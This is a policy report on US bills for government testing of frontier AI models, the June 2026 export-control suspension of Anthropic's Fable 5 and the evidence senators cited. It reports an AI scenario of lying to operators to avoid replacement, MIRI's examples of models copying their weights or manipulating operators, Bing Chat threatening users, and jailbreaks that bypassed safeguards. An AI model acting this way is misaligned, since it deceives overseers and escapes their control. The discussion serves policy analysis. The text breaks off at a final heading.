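# US federal bills for government AI testing and the findings used to justify them

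## What do these bills propose, and what testing exists without them?

Since April 2024, members of the United States Congress have made a series of proposals for a federal body to test frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, such as the newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sponsors fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a utility's computers. Some also fear loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or escapes their oversight. Sponsors support their proposals with test results, many of which the developers themselves published.

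None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Federal officials already test frontier models under agreements with the companies, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Any assessment of the bills has to compare them with this existing arrangement.

### Voluntary tests, compulsory tests and licences

In a government evaluation program, officials or their contractors get access to a model, usually before the public does, give it tasks and record how it performs. They may get the same chat window that customers use, or a version of the model with the safeguards switched off. The testing could be similar under any of the proposed laws, but the laws differ in how far the developer can refuse and what happens after a bad result.

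When testing is voluntary, a developer can decline or stop cooperating without penalty. Mandatory testing legally requires the developer to submit its model to tests by the government or by government-approved testers, but does not by itself prevent the release of a model that scores badly. Licensing prohibits the developer from releasing the model until an authority approves it, as is the case for new prescription drugs in the United States.

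Four senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a licence for AI in 2024. The framework attached to their U.S. Senate letter (2024) would require developers to "undergo evaluation and obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release". The bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 starts instead from a duty to take part in testing. A testing duty comes close to a licence if developers must wait for the results and a regulator can block release.

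### What the tests measure

The findings in this debate come from several kinds of test, which support different conclusions. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, a tester might put it on a practice computer network and count the machines it breaks into. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester might give the model a job as an office assistant, let it come across an email about its own replacement, and watch whether it lies to its operator to prevent that. Researchers call it scheming when an AI system deceives its designers or operators about its abilities, aims or actions. A model may be able to deceive but hardly ever do so, so a capability score provides little evidence about propensity.

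An uplift study tests people as well as the model. Researchers might ask two groups of volunteers to plan the same laboratory procedure, one using only the internet and the other also using an AI model, and have experts grade the plans. If the group with the model does no better, the model's answers were no more useful than the internet alone, even if they looked alarming.

In red teaming, experts attack a model or its safeguards as an adversary would. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing its model Fable 5 before it launched in June 2026. They were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable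 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of behaviours rather than the single behaviour a narrow jailbreak unlocks.

Developers gather much of this evidence in a system card, the report they publish with a new model. A typical card might give the model's score in a hacking exercise and describe the filter the company added in response. Readers largely have to trust the company's choice of tests and its account of them.

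### How a bill moves through the Senate

After a senator introduces a bill, it gets a number such as S. 2938 and goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full Senate. It does not have to do any of this, and most bills go no further. The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor, and opponents can usually prolong debate there until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it.

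A senator can try to bypass the usual process by asking for unanimous consent, and the Senate then passes the bill at once unless any senator objects. The procedure suits uncontroversial bills, and using it for a contested one mostly serves to make an opponent object in public.

After a bill passes the Senate, the House of Representatives must pass the same text before the president can sign it. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill against sexually explicit deepfakes, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 but was still not law on 3 August, the date of the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe. The tracker includes only one enacted law, which also concerns explicit images.

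Bills also lapse if they have not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced. To revive one, a sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The Congress in which Romney served ended on 3 January 2025. The present one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and every testing bill now pending will lapse then unless it becomes law first.

### Testing without a statute

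Presidents have filled some of the gap with executive orders, which can instruct federal agencies to use their existing legal powers but cannot give them new ones. The next president can cancel these orders.

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to the Romney group's letter, developers had to inform the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, as did cloud companies when foreign customers trained models of that size. These reporting requirements did not make a model's release depend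 on any test.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The testing did not depend on the order, so it continued. In November 2023 the Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it kept testing models.

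The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that many other leading developers joined the voluntary testing in 2026, and argues that companies could share any model with new abilities a few weeks before release without legislation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every frontier developer. The wider membership partly addresses the gap in coverage but not the lack of public reporting, and companies can still leave voluntarily.

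Trump issued his own order on the subject, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. In April Anthropic had announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the White House spent the following weeks deciding how to respond. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The framework lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get it early.

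The access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before its public release. An earlier outline of the order suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

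As a writer at Just Security explained, the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit by order alone. It needed a power that Congress had already granted, or a new law, and the order invoked no such power. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order does more than its disclaimer suggests, because it provides for a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a compulsory system would need first.

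That is fair for cyberattacks, but the benchmark measures nothing else. A model that was highly capable in virology, or that often deceived its operators, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason, even though those dangers are among the ones that most concern the bills' sponsors. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order itself left the key term undefined and provided no new money, and that the review could miss risks if major developers did not take part or if the time was too short.

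Outsiders cannot check how the framework turned out. The administration reportedly finished it in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The group Protect Democracy is suing over its request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unknown which models the framework covers.

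### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small set of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, and within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

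The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under a 2018 statute. Those rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public rulemaking, as it had done before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

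It is uncertain whether existing export law covers AI models used over the internet. A customer who uses a model this way never receives its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software run as an online service. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members doubted the existing law was enough.

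The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The government acted on a report describing how researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said this enabled a cyber weapon to work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

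Anthropic replied most fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its staff gave the same flaws to less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and many of them could also identify the flaws. Every model they tried, including the eight they name, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic is an interested party, but the comparison is specific and rivals could repeat it. The government's letter had given no details of its concern.

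The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Both models were back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, interprets this promise as an attempt to avoid another interruption.

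US officials helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the model went on sale. Three days after it did, the government acted on a private company's report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected at the time that the government had made the decision without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, and called the outcome the worst version of a licensing regime. Insurance Journal (2026), in a news report, also wrote that the administration had moved to the licensing that its order had disclaimed.

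The fullest case for that view is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner, a severe critic of Trump who repeated the label in his October article, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. The important step concerns OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked for the restriction. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

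The licensing label fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. Anthropic's model was already in customers' hands, so its case was a recall. OpenAI showed its model to officials and held back the wide release until they agreed, as a company would under a licence. No known rule required OpenAI to wait, and Conner infers the threat from the timing. That inference is reasonable because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight.

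A proper licensing law would also give a developer things that neither company had, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, asked the administration for details on these points in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August. They accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but complained that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models, and they wanted a framework set in statute. Anthropic had asked for much the same on the night of the shutdown, when it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

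### The main proposals

The names and sponsors of bills from 2025 onwards come from Steptoe, which on 3 August 2026 listed all of them as having advanced no further than introduction.

- April 2024: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks (a letter, never a bill). Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King
- December 2024: Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Maggie Hassan
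- 2025: TEST AI Act, S. 1633. Ben Ray Luján
- 2025: VET AI Act, S. 2615. John Hickenlooper
- September 2025: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal
- 2026: Future of Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 3952. Todd Young
- 2026: AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Jay Obernolte, Valerie Foushee, Brian Babin
- 2026: Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061. Mark Warner
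- 2026: FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan

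## What did the Romney-led senators propose in 2024?

On 16 April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a plan for regulating frontier models to the Senate's bipartisan AI working group. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the group's three other members were preparing a guide to future AI legislation. Romney, a Utah Republican, had told a Senate hearing the previous September that AI terrified him more than it gave him hope, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*. The plan ran to about two pages and left many details unsettled. In December the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that filled in most of those details but dropped the plan's central feature, a licence.

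### The April framework

The framework covered the danger that people would use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In their letter, the senators also acknowledged disinformation, fraud, bias and threats to privacy, but left those problems to other legislation. To support the framework, they cited warnings from federal officials and early studies of what an attacker could learn from chatbots.

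The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A specialised biology model trained with a thousandth of that computing power would not have been covered, no matter how much it could help someone design a virus. According to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the framework applied only to models that did not exist yet.

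The senators proposed duties at three stages:

- Hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and heavy use to an oversight body. They would also check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. The government could then learn about a large project even if its developer kept quiet.
- Development. A developer would notify the oversight body before it started training a frontier model. It would build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft and leaks. It might also have to report on these precautions.
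- Deployment. The developer would put the finished model through an evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing it. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four dangers were good enough.

The licence would have tiers. A developer could publish a low-risk model for anyone to download, while a riskier model might go only to vetted customers or have limited public use.

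This is licensing in the full sense, though it is narrower than the system for prescription drugs, whose makers also have to show that the product works. A chatbot could have been licensed even if it gave terrible medical advice. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed a federal licensing agency for advanced models in 2023, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports.

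The senators did not settle who should issue the licences, but offered four options. Congress could create a committee of several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. It could instead use the Commerce Department, which already had NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control arm. Another option was the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets. Or Congress could create a new agency. In each case, the staff would include AI engineers and specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, and other agencies could lend the specialists.

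The framework did not describe the evaluation, set a deadline for the decision, or provide for appeals or penalties. The senators called it the start of a dialogue and invited comments until 17 May.

That month, Schumer and his colleagues in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide that supported funding for NIST's testing work, the US AI Safety Institute and assessments of how AI might worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They left legislation to the Senate's committees. Roll Call judged that the guide had largely avoided discussing the threat to human survival, and reported that IBM was lobbying against any licensing regime. IBM preferred to let courts hold developers and users liable after harm occurred. In June, Romney said his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move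 as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

### The December bill

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Hassan as cosponsors. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days of becoming law. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have run the office.

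The sponsors had chosen Commerce from their list of options but kept some of the committee model. The office had to coordinate with eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, and each had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. It could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorised $50 million, but Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. NIST's AI Safety Institute could offer developers technical help and advice on reducing risks, but had no power to approve or block a release.

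The office would have much greater powers. It would design a safety evaluation for developers to use, set mandatory standards for red teaming, review models before release and block any it considered too dangerous. It could also fine companies that broke the rules.

The threshold stayed at 10^26 operations. The sponsors expanded the list of dangers to five by adding radiological weapons, such as bombs that scatter radioactive material. They also added a condition that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". That would cover a foreign model sold to Americans, but the wording is awkward because a model awaiting review is not accessible to users anywhere. The sponsors evidently meant to include unreleased models, since the review happens before release and their definition of a developer covers anyone preparing to start a training run.

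The bill would require the evaluation to compare the model with a baseline of how well a person could create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model, as an uplift study does. The baseline includes help from AI models below the threshold, so as smaller models improved, a large one would have to offer more dangerous help to exceed it. That makes sense for judging one product, but it could make a steady rise in danger across all models hard to see.

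### One model from chip purchase to release

Suppose the bill has become law and the office has issued its rules. An American company buys 120,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, to train a general-purpose model.

The chip seller would not have to investigate this buyer, because the mandatory customer checks apply only to dealings with foreign persons. The seller would have to collect a foreign buyer's name, the place where the chips will be used and details of who ultimately owns the business. It would also have to report customers who might threaten national security. Cloud companies would have the same duties when renting computing power to foreigners.

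The company installs the chips in one data centre. Together they can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second, which is above the bill's reporting threshold of 10^20, so the owner must give the office its name and the facility's location. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would fall well below that threshold but could still reach the training threshold in under four months, so a developer could train a covered model without anyone having to report the data centre.

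Training takes 3 × 10^26 operations, or about ten weeks if the chips average 40% of their theoretical speed. The company does not have to tell the government before it starts training. While it selects data and trains the model, it must follow the office's red-teaming standards, which can address only the five listed dangers. It must also protect the model's weights under security standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and report to the office on both.

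The company now wants to give a few trusted customers a preview. The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so even this small release requires the evaluation. Company staff run the office's test themselves. They might run an uplift study to measure how much the model helps people plan to grow a dangerous virus, and check whether the safeguards stop it from helping. They send the results to the under secretary with written notice of the planned release.

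The under secretary can choose not to review the notice. If there is a review, the office must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. The office has no deadline for accepting the notice, so a slow official could legally prolong the process. The reviewers grade the company's results against a standard rubric, check its compliance with the other rules, and can demand any further material they consider necessary.

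In this case, the reviewers find that users can easily get around the model's refusals to answer questions about viruses. The under secretary may prohibit the release of a tested model only if it poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The company must learn the decision within five days of the end of the review and receive an explanation.

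The company can then improve the safeguards and request another review, which the office must prioritize and complete within 90 days. It can also appeal to the commerce secretary, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. If the company tries a second review and then an appeal, the official stages alone could last 280 days, while competitors release new models every few months. The bill does not provide for a court appeal, though companies can usually challenge an agency's final decision under general administrative law.

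Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. The office would have to fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaking any of the bill's rules. A company that released a model without the evaluation would face only the fine, because the office would not yet have prohibited the model. The fines could total at most $365 million a year, which a very large developer might be able to afford. The attorney general's power to go to court would probably have been the stronger deterrent, since a judge could order the company to stop.

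### From a licence to a veto

The April framework would have required developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The bill's most important change was to let them release a model unless the government blocked it, which made the bill a system of compulsory testing with a government veto.

The government's part in the testing also shrank. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test". Officials would write the questions and grade the answers, but the developer would take the test unsupervised. Reviewers might have been able to request the model itself under their right to additional materials, but the bill does not mention such access. By then, the AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already gave it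 access to their new models, which the bill did not guarantee officials.

The same summary says the bill includes "a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". Both FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) repeated the phrase, which does not appear in the bill. The effect would have been similar if the under secretary did nothing, because the developer could then go ahead. But once a review had begun, no rule required officials to favour release in a close case.

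FedScoop described the 90-day period as a window that developers would have to give the office, but the deadline in the U.S. Senate text applies to the reviewers. No clause expressly prohibits a company from releasing a model the day after it sends its notice. The commerce secretary could have closed this gap, since the bill allowed regulations on timing. An official could also prohibit a model after its release, and the company would then have to cut off its customers. If the company had published the weights, however, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

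The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. It let the under secretary prohibit deployment, but gave no explicit power to approve it for some users and refuse it for others. The framework would have suited a model like Mythos 5, the Anthropic system that went only to selected security partners in June 2026. Under the bill, officials who wanted to restrict a model to certain users would have had to negotiate for that, perhaps by threatening a ban.

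At the earlier stages, the sponsors dropped the requirement to give notice before training and limited the required customer checks to foreigners. They also replaced sellers' reports of large purchases with reports by data centre owners. The government would therefore have known less about an American developer's plans until the model was nearly ready.

Moran said the group had written the bill after hearing from the technology industry, government and others. The retreat from licensing fits what IBM had wanted, although Moran did not attribute any change to a company's request. In exchange for a weaker default, developers would have got a defined test, time limits and a right to an explanation, none of which the framework had offered.

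### Misuse and loss of control

The April framework dealt with people who use AI to cause harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, told Romney's office that the framework was an excellent first step. MIRI (2024) recommended extending it to what it called model autonomy, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the AI system itself, even when its user means well.

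MIRI's examples, none of which requires a terrorist, included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer, or manipulates its operators in pursuit of its own goals. Its real-world example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023, behavior Microsoft had neither intended nor foreseen. MIRI acknowledged that the harm was minor, but argued that similar failures would matter much more as models became more capable and worked with less supervision. It also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test for such risks, so the senators would have been making a voluntary practice compulsory.

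Its main recommendation was to require tests for autonomy during training as well as before release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it, so a check at the point of sale may come too late if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

The weak point in this proposal was the quality of the available tests. MIRI conceded that researchers did not know how to find the full range of a model's abilities, and that testing for autonomy was harder than testing for misuse. Legally requiring an unreliable test could create false confidence. But MIRI noted that hidden abilities are also hard to draw out in misuse tests. The senators were prepared to require those tests, so this difficulty is not a good reason to leave autonomy out altogether.

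The bill did not adopt the recommendation. Section 5(c)(1)(D) barred the under secretary from requiring tests for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and the red-teaming standards had the same limit. An official worried about models deceiving their operators could have studied the problem and reported on it to Congress, as the bill required every two years, but could not have ordered a developer to test for it.

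The cyber category would have covered a little of MIRI's concern. A test that shows a model can break into a company's network is relevant whether a criminal directs the attack or the model starts it unprompted. But such a test evaluates the model's capability to attack, not its propensity to do so. The security standards might also have made it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. MIRI had said that measures against thieves would at first help prevent this.

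In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their designers did not intend). The limits on testing make that description hard to defend. Romney's public language had also narrowed. In April he spoke of risks to national security "and our humanity at large", but in December he mentioned only national security.

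MIRI made two further recommendations that bear on how well the tests would have worked. One was to use outside auditors, because AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". The bill partly addresses this objection by having the government evaluate the test results. But the company would still run the tests, and a tester who doesn't try hard to get dangerous help from a model will report that it gives little.

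MIRI's other recommendation was to let the regulator change the compute threshold quickly. It cited research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months as training methods improve. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in December 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later and fall outside the law, despite being just as dangerous. The bill required the commerce secretary to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years, and Congress would have had to pass another law to adopt them.

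### The end of the bill

Senate leaders sent the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Romney introduced it, and it went no further. The American Institute of Physics tracker *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists only the bill's introduction.

The sponsors introduced the bill 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and it lapsed with that Congress. The Senate Press Gallery's *Friday, January 3, 2025* (2025) records the end as 11:45 a.m. on 3 January 2025. The bill's supporters had not expected it to pass. The day after it was introduced, the Center for AI Policy wrote that it had come too late for that Congress and called it a blueprint for 2025. Romney had also presented it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

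Romney decided not to seek a second term after many Utah Republicans turned on him for opposing Trump, whom he had twice voted to convict in impeachment trials. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reported that John Curtis would replace him in January 2025. Romney's four cosponsors stayed in the Senate, but other senators led the main testing bills that followed. Hawley and Blumenthal reused the 10^26 threshold in their September 2025 bill.

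## What evidence did the Romney group rely on?

The senators relied mainly on warnings, and their case for a law rested on what later models might do. In their April 2024 letter they cited only five works that involved testing an AI model on chemistry, biology or nuclear material, and in the December bill they cited none. Researchers had by then shown that chatbots could answer dangerous questions accurately. But when RAND and OpenAI compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, they found little or no sign that the chatbot helped. Both published their results before the April letter, but the senators cited neither study.

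### What the senators cited

The U.S. Senate letter has 28 footnotes. The first six concern problems that the senators left to other legislation, such as fraud and bias. Most of the rest lead to statements by governments and officials:

- Official reports. These include the Defense Department's 2023 biodefence review, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a Homeland Security threat assessment and a British government report on frontier AI.
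- Testimony, speeches and expert opinion. The speakers include FBI director Christopher Wray and Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. Stevens told a Senate committee that a small group with sufficiently powerful AI tools could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat.
- Trials of AI models. Carnegie Mellon researchers studied how language models could assist with chemical research. The think tank RAND had published preliminary results on planning biological attacks, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had questioned models about biological weapons, and a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had asked chatbots about pandemics. The fifth item is an article by Matt Korda, who got a chatbot to give instructions for a dirty bomb.

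For cyberattacks, the senators cited a journal article, posts by two security companies and a Europol report, all on how chatbots could help attackers. Their nuclear evidence was the thinnest, with only one trial on radioactive material, reported in an article by Korda. Korda wrote that the chatbot's first answers contained information widely available online, though further questions produced more precise answers.

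The senators described the biological trials cautiously, writing that certain models "could produce outputs that could assist" in developing a biological weapon. They also admitted that a dedicated person, particularly one with training, could already find much of this information online. They argued that the danger would become clearer once a single tool gathered the knowledge and gave it to beginners who typed simple questions. Supporting this claim about uplift requires an uplift study.

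By December the argument no longer included the trials. The U.S. Senate bill opens with five findings, which list the agencies whose officials had warned about AI and weapons and add that advanced models "could one day" help terrorists or hostile states. The only specific event they mention is a Senate hearing in September 2023. In the press releases for the framework and the bill, the Office of Senator Jack Reed and the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan attributed the same forecast to unnamed experts in government, industry and academia.

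In August 2023 Romney told an audience in Utah that about 100 scientists in the world could duplicate the smallpox pathogen, and that with AI a million people would be able to, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. He gave a recent briefing as his source. But his letter later cited an MIT exercise whose organisers judged smallpox to be out of reach for non-scientists. When Roll Call interviewed him in June 2024, Romney complained that no federal rule yet restricted actions that could have existential consequences, but the article does not quote him citing any test.

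He did describe one controlled experiment at the September 2023 hearing. Boston Consulting Group had given some of its management consultants access to AI and withheld it from others, and those with access did better work in most cases. The experiment had the right design for the question, but it tested a different job.

### The hearing behind the bill

Romney and Hassan led that hearing, and the transcript, U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that the evidence was unsettled. Jeff Alstott of RAND said in his opening statement that existing AI could assist non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Hassan then asked about a researcher who had told senators the week before that his team got Meta's AI system to provide instructions for a biological weapon, for $800 and a few hours' work. Alstott answered that there was a risk but that researchers were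 still working out its size. He said RAND was running an experiment on this question, but he could not comment on the intermediate results.

Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed about the importance of chatbots. He said the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low, so screening orders for synthetic DNA and managing genomic data better probably deserved higher priority. Alstott replied later in the hearing that information had been among the last barriers to biological weapons. He said someone who knows how to design a nuclear bomb must still get fissile material, whereas a pandemic virus multiplies in people's own cells.

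History partly supports each of them. A third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried several times in the 1990s to make and use biological weapons. Allen used the case to show that a small organisation could complete many steps that had once needed a state programme. But the group failed even though it had members with formal scientific training, so knowing more than the average person was evidently not enough.

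The sponsors adopted much of Alstott's advice. He had recommended that owners of large computing clusters report them, that developers protect their models from theft, and that independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and again before release. Versions of the first two proposals appear in both the framework and the bill, and the third became the framework's licence. Alstott had also asked that gene synthesis companies check their customers and screen the genetic material they make. The senators left both proposals out, although Murdick, the sceptic on the panel, agreed with him about screening. In the bill's findings, they cited the hearing as evidence of the danger but did not mention Murdick's doubt.

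### The biological trials in the letter

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported the classroom exercise at MIT in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* The organisers divided students and instructors without scientific training into three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and other chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols and discussed how someone without the skills might get materials and help. They answered most questions freely. Two groups used jailbreaks they had found online to get round occasional refusals. The third group met no refusals because its members posed as people worried about laboratory accidents.

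From this the organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. An hour-long exercise with about ten people is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Nobody did any laboratory work, there was no comparison group without chatbots, and the participants had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues themselves called their work a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous set of experiments. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a new pandemic, mainly because the public did not know of a suitable virus. The exercise is decent evidence that safeguards were weak in 2023, but it provides little evidence about uplift.

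Gryphon's work was more systematic. Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that Anthropic had hired the company to red-team its models. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. A Gryphon scientist who had worked with a pandemic-capable virus found that the models could solve common laboratory problems at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

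The senators' letter did not mention the result most useful to their argument, a comparison of models over time. Gryphon put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Extrapolating from this measured trend, Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes, and that models able to give real help with misuse might exist within a year.

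Casagrande also said the red teaming did not establish that the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or that a model supplied it better than a search engine or a library. Gryphon had been helping RAND with its experiment on that question. In the early results, teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and said nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to measure how much the models helped.

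The senators cited RAND's first report, published in 2023. In its summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND said that models could generate concerning text but left the operational impact to future research. The RAND and Gryphon footnotes therefore cite overlapping work by people who said that the decisive comparison had yet to be made.

### Evidence that the senators did not cite

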